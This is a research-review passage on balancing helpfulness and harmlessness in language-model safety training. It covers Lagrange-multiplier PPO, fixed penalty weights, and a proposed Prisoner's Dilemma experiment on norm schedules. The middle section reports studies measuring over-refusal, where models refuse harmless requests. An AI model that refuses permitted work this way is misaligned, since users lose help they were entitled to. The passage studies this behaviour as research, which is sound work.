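Training for helpfulness and harmlessness at once avoids having to choose which to train first, but the designer still has to balance them. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier that they adjusted according to the average harm score. They started from Alpaca-7B, which could already hold a conversation, so they added the safety term after the model had basic competence.

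They compared the multiplier with fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Harmlessness suffered at the two lowest weights, and helpfulness suffered at the three highest. The middle weights, 1 and 2, still gave smaller improvements than the multiplier, but a better fixed weight might lie in the wide gap between 2 and 5. In Spoor and colleagues' robot experiments, the best fixed weights did about as well as an adaptive multiplier.

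Dai and colleagues repeated the process three times, collecting new human judgements each time and adding new attack prompts from the second round on. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and the model also became more helpful. By the third round, the model was already fairly safe, so training mostly maintained its harmlessness.

Other researchers prefer not to adjust the penalty's weight during training. Wachi and colleagues argue that measurements of a language model's safety are too noisy to guide these adjustments, and that repeated training runs take too much computing time. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average harm score is above the limit. Human judges preferred their model to the alternatives in about 60% of comparisons, but Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model, so it is unclear which change helped. *Safe Inference-Time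 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer, so the penalty needs no training schedule.

### Over-refusal as a form of inaction

A language model can keep harm low by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it is the counterpart of inaction in robots. As with inaction, they have to count it directly, because a low helpfulness score can also result from bad answers.

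Sam and colleagues did this with ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. A second model sorted the answers into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. With ordinary sampling, models whose safety data started 0% or 20% of the way through training complied slightly more often than those where it started later. So an early start didn't lead to the inaction that a heavy early penalty can cause in robots. With SafeBeam, early starts led to slightly more refusals, but more of the remaining answers were helpful.

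The strength of safety training has a clearer effect on over-refusal than its timing does. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), halving the weight on harmful training examples made the model more willing to answer harmless requests on most tests, but its safety scores fell from 0.96 to 0.86 on one benchmark and from 0.98 to 0.88 on another.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) varied the weight on a constraint meant to preserve safety while a model trained to become more capable. With a weight of 0, the model became capable but much less safe. At 0.5, it refused about 90% of harmful requests. Very high weights made it less capable and sharply increased over-refusal. The main experiments used a weight of 0.8, which kept over-refusal below 18%.

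### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to compare adding a moral norm or a language model's safety training gradually with adding it all at once. In the closest language-model experiment, by Tzannetos and colleagues, tightening a limit slowly often worked better than tightening it quickly, but the limit was on answer length.

A test using the Prisoner's Dilemma would need few resources. An agent could train for 500 episodes with its own points as the reward. It would keep that reward afterwards, while the penalty for defecting against a cooperator rose to 3, either at once or over the next 300 episodes. Researchers could measure how often the agent broke the norm, how many points it earned, and how often it gave an answer that wasn't allowed.

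In the points table, defecting earns 1 extra point in a round, so an agent that considers only that round should stop defecting against cooperators once the penalty passes 1. On a straight-line ramp, the penalty passes 1 after 100 episodes. The best choice would still change suddenly, as it does for the robot among the hazards, so a ramp could help only by keeping each update small.

A planned schedule also assumes that the designer knows the norm in advance. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* objects to training in fixed stages because a moral agent should be able to learn new obligations from feedback. Training one network at a time also wastes experience that could train several networks. The paper suggests learning the task and the moral constraints from the same experience, so that the agent can learn a new obligation whenever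 someone points it out.
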